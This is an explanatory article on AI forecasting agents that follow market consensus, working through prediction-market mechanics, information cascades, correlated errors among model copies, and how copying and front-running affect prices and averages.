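# AI forecasting agents that follow market consensus, and what happens to the information in prediction markets

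## How markets and averages pool information, and how AI forecasters come to see the price

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay 1 if a stated event happens and 0 if it does not. Traders buy when they think the price is too low and sell when they think it is too high. The price at which buying and selling balance can be read as a probability, so a price of 0.60 implies a 60 per cent chance. A forecast aggregate gives a probability without trading, by taking the mean or median of many people's forecasts. Both are useful because participants know different things. One may have read the court filings while another works in shipping, and a single number can reflect some of what each knows. Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the best-known markets, now handle billions of dollars in trades every month, while the forecasting site Metaculus publishes aggregates of forecasts and does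 not run a market.

AI systems now make forecasts alongside people. Most are large language models, programs that learn from huge quantities of text, and with a search tool they can research a question and return a probability. Many can also see the consensus, meaning the current market price or the published aggregate. An AI forecaster that repeats the consensus adds no information to it. If enough of them do this, the consensus could stop incorporating new evidence while appearing as well supported as before.

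Some products sold as "agents" use the market price as an input and make no forecast of their own. In September 2026, the investing app Public began letting customers deploy AI agents on Kalshi (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). Each agent turns a customer's request into fixed rules, such as buying or selling when the odds move, and the customer must approve the rules before they take effect.

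### Two expectations about AI traders

The fear that AI will cause herding in markets comes largely from financial authorities, who had shares and bonds in mind. For its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) consulted investors, exchanges and academics, who named herding and market concentration as a key risk of wider AI adoption. They worried most about firms taking their trading strategies from open-source models trained on the same vendors' data. IMF staff added that AI models "may herd and produce rather similar decisions", especially under stress.

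The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, shared the worry that year and explained how firms might come to use the same models. Firms may imitate one another's choices, or find that only a few models are good enough. A model may also improve as more firms use it, which attracts others. And where vendors keep their training data secret, firms can rely on the same data without knowing it. A shock could then affect a whole group of firms "as if it were a single institution". AI adoption in finance appears to have accelerated since, according to the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). In its comments on that draft, the advocacy group Better Markets complained that the FSB still treated correlated behaviour mainly as a by-product of shared suppliers, and so understated it.

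The opposite expectation is that cheap AI research will make prices better informed. It extends an older hope about human traders. Dan Schwarz, who runs the AI forecasting company FutureSearch, describes that hope in Asterisk (2026) as the belief that building better markets and attracting more bettors will improve accuracy. His data partly support it. Among markets that lasted 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate, but among shorter ones he found no statistically significant relationship. Many worthwhile questions attract hardly any traders. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets averaged $8,000 each. One of them, on whether German cases would pass 35,000 in the last week of December 2021, stood at 3 per cent a week before the Omicron variant hit, and it resolved "yes". An AI agent costs little to run and can be put to work on a dull question as easily as on an election,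 so Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, expects AI to draw decent information even from markets with $10 of volume.

IMF staff also found a sign of better prices in the stock market. When the US Federal Reserve publishes the minutes of its rate-setting meetings, the first 45 seconds of price movement now come closer to where the price stands after 15 minutes than they used to. The evidence is limited, though, because the comparison has only fifteen events on each side. It also splits the periods at the publication of a 2017 paper on the design that underlies language models, so the "after" period includes years when few traders can have used one.

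Some markets could end up with many agents that share the same source of judgement, as feared, while others could attract agents that look where nobody else is looking, as hoped. To judge which is more likely in a given market, we need to know how evidence gets into a price.

### Contracts and scores

Someone who thinks an event has a 70 per cent chance and buys a contract at 0.60 expects to make 0.10 on it. Trading for such profits moves the price towards traders' estimates, but the price can stay wrong if the profit is too small. Suppose a contract costs 0.95 and is almost certain to pay 1 in a year. The return is a little over 5 per cent, so a trader who can get 6 per cent on government bonds has no reason to buy the contract and correct its price. The best offer to buy is also usually lower than the best offer to sell, and analysts take the midpoint as the probability.

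The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0 and lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.60 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it does not. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected score is

$$(f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. If the true chance is 0.60, a perfect forecast has an expected score of 0.24, and forecasts of 0.50 and 0.70 both have 0.25. An error of ten percentage points adds only 0.01 on average, while the outcome of a single question can change the perfect forecast's score by 0.20. It therefore takes many questions to tell a good forecaster from a fair one, or to detect whether an AI forecast improves on the market price.

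### One trade with an automated market maker

On a question that few people follow, a trader with something to contribute may find nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson designed the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) for this situation. It is an automated market maker: a formula that always quotes a price and pays traders, on average, for moving it towards the truth. Its cost function is

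$$C(\mathbf{q}) = b \log\Big(\sum_i \exp(q_i/b)\Big)$$

Here q_i is the number of contracts that traders hold on outcome i, the logarithm is natural, and b sets how much money it takes to move the price. The price of outcome i is exp(q_i/b) divided by the sum of the same expression over all outcomes. A trader who changes the holdings from **q** to **q′** pays C(**q′**) − C(**q**). In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) ran a market of language-model traders on this rule with b = 100, which is also the value used here.

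A market on a yes-or-no question opens with no contracts outstanding, a price of 0.50, and a cost function of 100 × log 2 = 69.3. A trader who rightly believes the chance is 0.60 buys "yes" contracts until the price reaches 0.60, which takes 100 × log 1.5 = 40.5 contracts. The cost function is now 100 × log 2.5 = 91.6, so she has paid the difference, 22.3. If the event happens, she collects 40.5, for a profit of 18.2; otherwise she loses the 22.3. Her expected profit is 0.6 × 18.23 − 0.4 × 22.31 = 2.01.

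She cannot do better by holding back or exaggerating, and in this sense the LMSR rewards honest beliefs. Moving the price only to 0.55 would give her an expected profit of 1.50, and moving it to 0.65 would give 1.47. Moving it to 0.70 would lose money on average. Whoever set up the market funds these profits, and with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50 they can lose at most 69.3, however many people trade.

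A second trader then arrives with separate evidence of the same strength. The first trader's evidence raised the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, and the second's multiplies them by 1.5 again, to 2.25:1. He buys another 40.5 contracts, and the price rises to 0.69. If a forecasting site had asked the two traders separately, each would have said 0.60, and so would their average. The market did better because the second trader could infer the first trader's evidence from the price and add his own. But if both had read the same newspaper article, 0.69 would count one piece of evidence twice, and 0.60 would be the correct forecast.

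A third trader who knows only the price has no reason to trade. With the price at 0.60, she expects any purchase to break even at best, so she leaves the price unchanged. On a site that averages forecasts, her forecast of 0.60 would count as much as anyone else's.

### Why independent errors cancel

Averaging works because errors in opposite directions cancel. If one forecaster is ten points too high and another ten points too low, their mean is exact. If N forecasters' errors are uncorrelated and have the same variance σ², the error of their mean has variance σ²/N, so averaging a hundred forecasters cuts the variance to a hundredth of a single forecaster's.

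If each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the mean's error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N instead. Setting this equal to σ²/N_eff gives the effective number of forecasters, which is how many fully independent ones would be worth as much as the group:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Ten forecasters with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to 10/1.9, or about 5.3, independent ones. With ρ = 0.7, they are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4.

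| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1.4 |

N_eff never exceeds 1/ρ, however many forecasters join. Each error can be split into a part that all forecasters share and a part that is the forecaster's own, and averaging reduces only the second. This matters for AI because anyone can run a thousand copies of a model, and 0.7 is a realistic value for ρ. Begin and colleagues measured roughly that among copies of one model answering quiz questions.

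The formula assumes that every forecaster is equally good and every pair equally correlated. Begin and colleagues offer it as a convenient stand-in for what a market does, and did not derive it from how LMSR prices move. In real forecasting, when an event with a true chance of 10 per cent happens, all the good forecasters miss together through bad luck. When researchers calculate correlations against outcomes, they therefore capture some shared luck as well as any shared mistakes. Agreement is also harmless if the forecasters agree because they are right.

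### Four routes from the consensus to the forecast

An AI forecaster can take in the consensus in four ways.

1. Through the prompt, the text that an operator hands to the model with the question. In the market that Begin and colleagues ran, every agent saw the current price before trading and bet only if its stated confidence was higher than the price of the outcome it favoured. Some exposure of this kind comes with trading, since nobody can judge whether 0.60 is cheap without knowing that the price is 0.60. An operator can still have the agent settle on its own estimate first.

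2. Through web search. Newspapers now quote market odds as news. In March 2026, as Schwarz recounts in Asterisk, the *Financial Times* reported that Polymarket's odds of US inflation reaching 2.8 per cent had risen above 90 per cent. An agent researching inflation that week could have picked up the price from an ordinary article, even if its operator had blocked Polymarket's own site.

3. Through pretraining text, the mass of documents from which a language model first learns. It contains old articles quoting odds and old forum arguments about whether the odds were right. On a question that has been open for years, a model's first guess may be the consensus of whenever its training text ends, and nothing in the answer need reveal where the number came from.

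4. Through the training reward. A developer who wants a better forecaster can adjust a model by rewarding probabilities that land close to the market price. The appeal is practical. Outcomes may take months to arrive and each is only a 1 or a 0, whereas the price is there today and carries much less luck. If the price is accurate, the model gets a good teacher cheaply. If the price is biased, the model learns the bias.

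The usual safeguard is a blind forecast, one made without access to the consensus. An operator can partly achieve this by keeping the price out of the prompt and filtering the search results. But the model's weights still hold whatever it learned from pretraining text or the training reward, so two agents that have never seen today's price can still lean towards the same earlier price.

### Copying, front-running, cascades and shared mistakes

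People use "herding" to describe several different things AI forecasters might do. Suppose a contract on whether a regulator will approve a merger by June is priced at 0.60.

An agent copies when it submits the consensus, or a forecast pulled towards it, instead of its own estimate. For example, its research into the merger might point to 0.75, but it submits 0.62. Copying is tempting because the consensus is often more accurate than the agent's own estimate, so the agent's Brier score may well improve. But copying makes the aggregate respond less to new information. Suppose five people have submitted independent forecasts with a mean of 0.40, and a sixth person with important news submits 0.80. The mean rises to 0.47. If fifteen agents had copied the 0.40 before the sixth person's forecast, the mean would have risen only to 0.42.

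Front-running means trading on an expected move in the consensus before the better-informed trader causing it has finished trading. Suppose a lawyer who has studied a merger starts buying contracts on it, and the price rises from 0.60 to 0.63. An agent with no knowledge of mergers recognises the pattern, buys, and later sells to her at 0.70. The price may reach the right level sooner, but the lawyer pays more for the rest of her contracts and has less reason to study the next merger.

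A private signal is evidence that one forecaster has and the consensus does not yet reflect. In an information cascade, each person rationally ignores their own private signal and follows earlier choices, so later choices reveal nothing new. Herding is a broader term. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) defines it as disregarding private information to follow market trends, whether or not doing so is rational. For example, an agent is herding if it has good reason to doubt that a merger will go through but buys because it saw six buyers in a row.

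AI agents can make correlated errors without following the market or each other. For example, two agents that run on the same model may both overlook that the regulator has lost its quorum and cannot vote before June, even if neither has seen the price or the other's forecast. Begin and colleagues attribute such errors to how developers train models and distinguish them from herding and cascades. Hansen and Lee also treat "model monoculture", in which everyone relies on similar models, as a separate source of correlated trading.

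These distinctions determine which remedies can work. Hiding the price prevents an agent from copying today's consensus but does nothing about the missing quorum. Mixing models from different developers should help with blind spots that come from one developer's training, but the models can still copy the same price. Warnings from financial authorities tend to blur these cases. The FSB uses "herding behaviour" to mean firms imitating one another's choice of data and models, after which the models' outputs can match without any model following another. The IMF's warning that models "may herd" refers to similar decisions, which copying, cascades or shared training could all produce. Even conclusive proof that language models stick to their private signals would not reduce the worry about shared models.

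## Cascade theory: when following others stops information from accumulating

Two independent papers founded the theory of information cascades in 1992, one by Abhijit Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch. The second, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, is easier to follow. Both explain how nearly everyone in a group of sensible people can get an answer wrong, even when the group together holds enough evidence to get it right.

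### A queue of people with one signal each

Suppose a regulator is equally likely to approve or block a merger. People in a queue take turns predicting "approve" or "block", and each wants only to be right. Each has one private signal, such as a conversation with a different official, that points to the correct outcome with probability q = 0.7. Errors in the signals are independent. Everyone hears the earlier predictions but not the signals behind them. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced follows their own signal, and *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule.

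Ines answers first. She has only her own signal, so she says what it indicates, and everyone can infer the signal from her answer. Joel answers next, knowing her signal and his own. If the two agree, he gives the same answer as Ines, and if they conflict, they cancel out and he follows his own. Either way, his answer reveals his signal too.

Mara is third. If Ines and Joel disagreed, their answers cancel and she is in the position Ines was in. If both said "approve", the odds of approval are (0.7/0.3)², or 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.845. If Mara's own signal is "block", the odds fall to 2.3 to 1, but approval is still the better bet at 0.70. She will say "approve" whatever her signal is, so others learn nothing from her answer. The next person has the same two informative answers to work from, reasons in the same way, and also says "approve", as does everyone after that.

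Arghal and colleagues write the general rule in terms of the public belief b, the probability that an outsider would give after hearing all the answers so far. An answer of "approve" changes it to

$$b' = \frac{qb}{qb + (1-q)(1-b)}$$

as long as b lies between 1 − q and q. Outside that range the answer carries no information and b stays where it is. In this example b stops at 0.845 or 0.155.

A cascade therefore starts as soon as one side leads by two. Each pair of answers is right twice with probability 0.49, wrong twice with probability 0.09, and split with probability 0.42, in which case the process begins again. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is wrong is

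$$\frac{(1-q)^2}{q^2+(1-q)^2} = \frac{0.09}{0.58} = 0.155$$

Once a cascade begins, it makes no difference how many more people follow. On average a cascade begins after 3.4 people, and the chance that none has begun after ten is 1.3 per cent. If 101 people with signals of the same accuracy voted independently, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 tries. The majority of seven such voters would be wrong 12.6 per cent of the time, which is still less often than a million people choosing in sequence.

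The rule for ties affects the chance of a wrong cascade. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' model, people toss a coin when their evidence balances, so Joel sometimes repeats Ines's answer against his own signal. This makes his agreement weaker evidence, but Mara still follows it, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 0.247.

| Accuracy of each signal | One person alone is wrong | Wrong cascade, ties go to own signal | Wrong cascade, ties go to a coin | Majority of 101 is wrong |
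|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.00001 |

When signals are weak, which is when pooling them would help most, listening to the queue hardly improves on deciding alone.

Banerjee's model differs in its details. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the three decades of work that followed, describes people choosing from a continuous range of options, of which exactly one pays. Some people have no signal, and the rest cannot tell whether theirs is right or pure noise. An option that someone has already picked might be the one that pays, while a neighboring option almost certainly is not, so people copy earlier choices.

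### Why cascades break easily

A cascade of a million people rests on the evidence of about two. Suppose that after the cascade has begun, a reporter publishes a "block" signal as accurate as anyone's. The lead falls from two to one, and the next person's own signal affects their choice again. Under the coin-toss rule, a less accurate published signal is enough, because nobody can be sure that the second person had a supporting signal. With q = 0.7, an accuracy of just 0.57 is enough.

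This fragility helps correct mistakes. In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how often people would end up in the right cascade if their signals were 75 per cent accurate. With no public signals, the thousandth person was in the right cascade 81 per cent of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raised that to 86 per cent, and ten raised it to 98 per cent.

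But if a newspaper that is right 71 per cent of the time publishes its view before Ines speaks, she should follow it even when her own signal disagrees, and so should everyone after her. The crowd is then wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of 15.5 per cent. A published consensus only slightly more accurate than each individual could do the same harm if people see it before they have formed a view.

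Both 1992 papers noted that keeping some early people from hearing the others would help. If the first eleven people in this queue answer without hearing one another and everyone else then hears all eleven, later answers are wrong at most 8 per cent of the time. In their later survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a result by Acemoglu and co-authors in which the nth person hears nobody with probability 1/n and everybody otherwise. Isolated people become ever rarer but still supply enough independent evidence for the rest to end up right. In that model, isolating people at fixed places in the queue instead of at random does not work.

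### Finer answers and stronger signals

A forecasting site avoids much of this problem by asking for a probability instead of "approve" or "block". If Ines submits 0.70 and Joel 0.50, everyone can see that Joel's signal pointed the other way. No cascade can form when each person's answer moves with every change in their evidence.

Rounding forecasts brings the problem back. If a site accepts only multiples of 0.05, a person whose evidence moves her estimate from 0.50 to 0.52 submits 0.50. The next person does the same, and nobody learns that both had evidence pointing the same way. In one version of the model in the survey, where signals had an accuracy of 0.51, raising the number of permitted answers from 3 to 49 made no difference because everyone still chose an answer at or near the middle. Fewer permitted answers are enough when signals are stronger. With an accuracy of 0.7, going from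 three to five permitted answers cut the typical final error from 0.5 to below 0.2.

The cascade also assumes that every signal is limited in strength. Lones Smith and Peter Sørensen found in 2000 that if there is no limit, so that occasionally somebody holds nearly conclusive evidence, people in the queue eventually settle on the truth. If there is a limit, the queue can settle permanently on the wrong answer.

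In an example from the survey, each person's signal is a number s between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of approval that the person would give on that evidence alone, and every value is possible. If the public odds of approval are r to 1, a person says "block" only when s is below 1/(1 + r), so each further "approve" raises the odds from r to r + 2. After ten in a row the odds are 21 to 1. If the ten people had published their signals and approval had been the truth, the odds would typically have reached thousands to one. Learning never quite stops, though, because an eleventh person who says "block" must have strong evidence, and the odds drop at once to about 1 to 2.

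So if there is no limit on how strong private signals can be, people in the queue eventually reach the right answer, but this can take a very long time. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that no data could show whether overwhelming evidence is extremely rare or never turns up. On a question that resolves in June, slow learning may be indistinguishable from no learning.

### How a price changes the argument

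The hundredth person in the queue can say "approve" on the same terms as Ines, but each purchase of a contract raises the price for the next buyer. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed the consequences in a 1998 model that the survey also sets out.

Suppose Ines and Joel have both bought "approve" contracts, raising the price to the public belief of 0.845. Mara's signal is "block", so her own estimate is 0.70. In the queue she would have said "approve", since 0.70 is more than a half. In the market she sells, because the price is 0.845 and she values the contract at only 0.70. With a favourable signal, her estimate would have been 0.927 and she would have bought. Her trade therefore reveals her signal, the price adjusts, and the next trader faces the same choice at a new price. As long as the price equals the public belief and is neither 0 nor 1, a good signal puts a trader's estimate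 above the price and a bad one puts it below, so the signal always determines the trade. Over time, the price converges on the truth.

Avery and Zemsky include market makers, who quote one price for buying and a lower one for selling. Some traders in the model are uninformed and trade at random, and the market makers' profits from them cover their losses to informed traders. Random trades slow learning but don't stop it. Suppose only one trader in ten has a signal that is right 70% of the time, and the rest buy or sell with equal probability. Six purchases in a row should raise the price from 0.50 to only 0.62. If all six traders had signals, the right price would be 0.994.

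The argument is strong, and it explains why following others is safer in a prediction market than in a show of hands. But it depends on market participants interpreting each trade correctly.

### When herding returns

Avery and Zemsky found that prices rule out herding when traders are unsure only about whether the news is good or bad. Herding can appear once the market is also unsure whether there is any news. Imagine the price stands at 0.62 after those six purchases, because on a normal day nine traders in ten know nothing. Lena knows that a court ruling came out this morning and that about half of today's traders have read it. She reads the ruling as unfavourable, but the six purchases are stronger evidence to her than to the market. Even after allowing for her own signal, she puts the chance of approval at 0.83, so she buys against that signal. Avery and Zemsky found that this kind of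 herding need not distort the price, because the market takes into account that such purchases carry little information.

In their model, serious mispricing was short-lived and arose only when there was also doubt about how good the traders' information was. This case is the most relevant to copying. Suppose again that six people buy in a row, starting from 0.50. If each acted on a separate signal, the right price is 0.994. If the first two had signals and the other four bought because they saw others buying, the right price is 0.845. A market that mistakes the copies for independent trades will set the price 15 points too high. The price will also be slow to fall back, because a seller with an unfavourable signal who makes the same mistake still puts the chance at 0.986, and so lowers the price by less than a point.

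A market whose traders allow for copying does better, but it still loses information. Suppose it was equally likely beforehand that all six traders had separate evidence or that four of them were copying. The right price after six purchases is then 0.87. An unbroken run of six is about five times as likely when four of the trades are copies, so the run itself suggests copying. That price is sensible, but when all six traders did have separate evidence, most of that evidence is lost. Because people cannot tell how many trades are copies, every genuine trade moves the price less than it should, even if nobody makes a mistake.

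The survey describes several other conditions that bring back some form of cascade. The simplest is trading costs. At a price of 0.99, a trader with a favourable signal of accuracy 0.7 would expect to gain 0.6 cents on a one-dollar contract, and one with an unfavourable signal would expect to gain 1.3 cents. If a trade costs two cents, neither will buy or sell, and the price stops reflecting traders' signals until news arrives from outside. At 0.50 the same signals are worth 20 cents, so trading costs mainly block information when prices are near 0 or 1.

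Differing motives can also stop information from accumulating. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino showed that when traders value an asset for private reasons, some will buy and others will sell regardless of their signals. In a prediction market, one such trader would be a supplier who buys "block" contracts as insurance against losing the merged firm's business. Cipriani and Guarino also estimated a version of the Avery and Zemsky model on data from the New York Stock Exchange and found evidence of herding that kept private signals out of prices. This suggests that the conditions for herding can arise even in a large, heavily traded market.

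### What Ostrovsky proved

In Avery and Zemsky's model, each trader trades only once. In reality, a few large traders may trade repeatedly and hold evidence back to profit from it later. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, proved that even with such traders, the price of a broad class of contracts converges, as the close of trading approaches, to the value the traders would agree on if they pooled everything they knew. This holds in every equilibrium, meaning whenever no trader could do better by changing strategy alone. One of his two models uses Hanson's market scoring rules, which include the LMSR.

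These contracts are "separable", which roughly means that traders can never get stuck at an uninformative price. As long as a contract's value is uncertain, at least one trader might have evidence that moves her estimate away from the price, and she can profit by trading on it.

For example, suppose a contract that is not separable pays 1 if the American and European regulators reach the same decision on the merger. Ada knows the American decision and Boris the European one, and each regulator was equally likely to approve or block, independently of the other. Ada's estimate of the contract's value is 0.50 whichever way the American decision went, and Boris's is also 0.50 whatever the European decision. With the price at 0.50, neither has any reason to trade, although together they know the answer for certain. This failure depends on the exact probabilities. If European approval had a chance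 of 0.60 instead, Ada's estimate would be 0.60 or 0.40 depending on what she knew, so she would trade, and Boris could work out the American decision from her trade.

Whether a contract is separable usually depends on which traders know what, and the people running a market rarely find that out. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) shows that very few contracts are separable regardless of how information is spread among traders. The main kind pays one amount in a single state of the world and another amount in all other states. When traders can buy extra signals while they trade, almost all contracts come to aggregate information as signals become cheaper, whoever the traders are. The change is abrupt, so a small fall in the cost of signals can make a failing market work, whereas the accuracy of a simple poll improves smoothly.

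This looks like good news for markets in which AI makes research cheap, but only for contracts that pay a different amount in every state, which are the ones the result covers. Galanis and Mikhalishchev mention generative AI as one reason that information is cheaper now. They also identify a class of contracts for which the market can fail to combine traders' information unless signals are free, however cheap they become. These contracts pay the same amount in two states, and pay more or less than that in two other states. An ordinary yes-or-no contract belongs to this class if at least two states lead to "yes" and at least two lead to "no". Suppose the two regulators almost always agree, and Ada and Boris both put the chance of agreement at 0.98 whatever they know. Under a scoring rule based on squared error, either could expect to earn at most 0.0196 by discovering the full truth. Unless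 research costs less than that, the price stays at 0.98, even on the rare occasions when their combined knowledge would show it to be wrong.

The theorem also assumes that traders start from the same prior beliefs, know what kinds of information the others might hold, and draw the right conclusion each time the price changes or stays the same. There must also be enough opportunities to trade. With a fixed number of trading rounds and several strategic traders, Ostrovsky needed an additional condition on their behaviour. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) relaxed one of these assumptions by letting some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that imprecision. Separable contracts then no longer guaranteed aggregation, and the market maker's opening price could affect where trading ended up. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether language models reason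 well enough for the theorem to hold.

### Agents that share one model

The cascade models assume that each person's signal is drawn independently. A hundred copies of one language model reading the same documents violate that assumption even before they see each other's actions. Ostrovsky's theorem allows traders to hold the same information, but it guarantees a price that reflects their pooled information. If ten agents hold the same signal of accuracy 0.7, the pool contains one signal and the right price is 0.70. Traders who treat the ten purchases as independent evidence will push the price to 0.9998, but the contract will still pay nothing 30 per cent of the time.

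Nobody in that example followed anyone, so a test for herding that looks for runs of similar trades would be misleading. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) criticised earlier research on financial markets for interpreting clusters of trades as herd behaviour. People also trade alike when they react to the same announcement, which is only "spurious" herding.

Extra copies of an AI agent can distort the price even if nobody misreads them. Some traders keep their own estimate and learn nothing from the price, the opposite of what Ostrovsky assumes. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proves that in markets of such traders, the price settles at an average of their beliefs. Under one common model of risk aversion, that average is the geometric mean. Suppose an expert believes 0.90 and an AI agent believes 0.60. If both are equally averse to risk,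 the price is about 0.79. Adding eight more copies of the agent lowers it to 0.64, although the copies bring no new evidence.

### Taking copies for independent evidence

Rational people in a cascade know that it rests on little evidence, so a small piece of news can break it. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin studied people who don't know this. In their 2010 model, which the survey summarises, everyone believes that each earlier person acted on a private signal alone, when in fact each had also learned from the people before them.

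The effect is easiest to see among forecasters who submit probabilities in turn. Each forecast already includes the information in the earlier ones, so a rational forecaster adds her own signal to the latest forecast alone. A naive forecaster adds hers to the sum of all the earlier forecasts. Let s₁ be the first person's signal, s₂ the second's and so on, each measured by its effect on the logarithm of the odds. If everyone is naive, the third forecast is s₃ + s₂ + 2s₁, because the first signal enters both directly and through the second forecast. The fourth is s₄ + s₃ + 2s₂ + 4s₁, and by the tenth, the first signal counts 256 times.

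The tenth forecast gives the first signal exactly as much weight as the other nine put together, so it leans the way the first signal pointed unless all nine others point the opposite way. When each signal is right 70 per cent of the time, late forecasters in a long queue are wrong about 30 per cent of the time, twice as often as in the ordinary cascade and no less often than if they had ignored everybody.

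Naive forecasters are also far too confident. If the first and third signals favor "approve" and the other eight favor "block", someone who saw all ten would put the chance of approval at 0.006, but the tenth naive forecaster is practically certain of approval. A published "block" signal then changes nothing, so naive crowds lack the fragility that lets rational crowds recover from their mistakes. Unlike an ordinary cascade, this failure occurs even though everyone can submit any probability they like.

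The same problem can affect an agent prompted with a list of other agents' forecasts, because a list of ten probabilities near 0.80 doesn't show whether they came from ten investigations or one. Assuming that everyone is copying doesn't solve the problem. Aislinn Bohren studied people who choose in sequence, where some see earlier choices, others see none, and everyone has to guess the share who see them. If the guess is roughly right, those who see earlier choices eventually reach the right answer, because the others keep adding new evidence. If people think copying is rarer than it is, they can become certain of something false. If they think it is more common than it is, their beliefs never settle, because they dismiss even long runs of agreement as copying and a few dissenters can change their minds.

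## Copying, front-running and the reward for finding things out

Copied forecasts damage an average and a market in different ways. Suppose a hundred forecasters all put the chance of a merger going through at 40 per cent. Ten do their own research, and the other ninety are agents that resubmit the published consensus. Then news raises the chance to 70 per cent, and the ten researchers change their forecasts to match.

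### Ninety copies in an average

If the site publishes the mean, the consensus goes from 40 to 43. In the next round the agents submit 43, the researchers stay at 70, and the mean rises to 45.7. A round later it is 48.1. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, because a tenth of the forecasters are independent. The mean needs seven rounds to get past halfway and 22 to come within three points of 70. If a round lasts a day and the question ends after two weeks, the final mean is 63. Without the agents, the mean would have reached 70 on the first day. If the researchers also hedge by submitting the midpoint between 70 and the published mean, each round closes only a twentieth of the gap.

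If the site publishes the plain median, the consensus never moves. Ninety of the hundred forecasts are 40, so the median is 40, and the agents look that up and submit it again. Even if all ten researchers forecast 99, the median would still be 40. It starts to move only when researchers make up at least half of the forecasters. Sites use the median because a few extreme forecasts have little effect on it, but this also prevents ten well-informed forecasters from moving it.

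A site can also give newer forecasts more weight. This helps unless copiers keep refreshing their forecasts, in which case it makes matters worse. Suppose a fresh forecast counts ten times as much as a stale one. If the agents submit once and never update, the ten fresh forecasts carry a weight of 100 against 90 for the stale ones, which raises the weighted median to 70 and the weighted mean to 56. But agents can refresh their forecasts with almost no effort. If they resubmit every hour and the researchers update once a week, the researchers' forecasts are stale for most of the week and carry a weight of 10 against 900. Each round then closes about 1 per cent of the gap between the consensus and the researchers' forecast, compared with 10 per cent for an unweighted mean.

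### The same ninety in a market

An agent that takes the price as its own estimate has no reason to trade. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) works out how this affects the price. The traders in its model follow the Kelly rule, which sets the stake that makes wealth grow fastest over many bets. A trader who believes the chance of "yes" is p and sees a lower price m stakes a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of her wealth on "yes", and she stakes nothing if p equals m.

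Many bettors stake only a fraction λ of what the rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is the same as following the rule in full with a belief somewhere between the price and one's own estimate. So λ measures how much a trader copies: at 1 she trusts only herself, and at 0 she simply accepts the price. The market price settles at

$$m = \frac{\sum_i \lambda_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i \lambda_i w_i}$$

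where w is each trader's wealth. A pure copier has λ = 0 and drops out of both sums. If all hundred forecasters have equal wealth, the ten researchers take the price to 0.70 at once, whether there are ninety copiers or nine million.

Partial copying is also less harmful here. If every trader pulls her belief towards the price to the same degree λ, then λ cancels and the price is unchanged, whereas the same copying makes an average slower to adjust. Agents distort the price if they bet on an outdated estimate. Ninety agents that still believe 0.40 and stake a fifth of the Kelly amount have a combined weight of 18 against the researchers' 10, which holds the price at 0.51.

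Cautious betting also makes prices less accurate in the longer run. Prices improve partly because money moves from traders who are usually wrong to traders who are usually right. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs who bet repeatedly on an event with a 50 per cent chance. When the traders staked the full amount given by the Kelly rule, the price tracked the share of all past rounds in which the event had happened. When they staked a fifth as much, the price kept swinging, roughly as if only the last 25 rounds counted.

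An agent that copies the market price does little harm as long as other traders are setting that price. It can do damage only by trading itself or by giving those traders a reason to stop trading.

### Trading ahead of a researcher

Take the LMSR market from the first section, with b = 100 and an opening price of 0.50, and a researcher whose findings put the chance at 0.60. The formula for her expected profit, as set out in *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015), uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far a price m is from a belief p:

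$$D(p\,\|\,m) = p\log\frac{p}{m} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-m}$$

Her expected profit is b times the amount by which her trade reduces this divergence. Moving the price from 0.50 to 0.60 earns her an expected 2.01. *LOPMM* (2026), a paper on automated market makers, reports that the operator loses, on average, b times the divergence between the closing and opening prices, whatever trades came in between. The traders' combined expected profit is therefore 2.01 however many of them trade, and the order of trading determines who gets it.

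Suppose an agent with no findings of its own can see her order coming. It buys first and moves the price to 0.55. She then buys until the price reaches 0.60 and expects to make 0.51, while the agent expects to make the other 1.50. If her research cost 1, she would expect a profit of 1.01 without the agent and a loss of 0.49 with it. She would expect a loss even if the agent moved the price only to 0.53. The agent might instead sell its contracts as soon as she has bought, which lowers the price and lets her buy again. The two then split the total expected profit about evenly, and she roughly breaks even after paying for her research.

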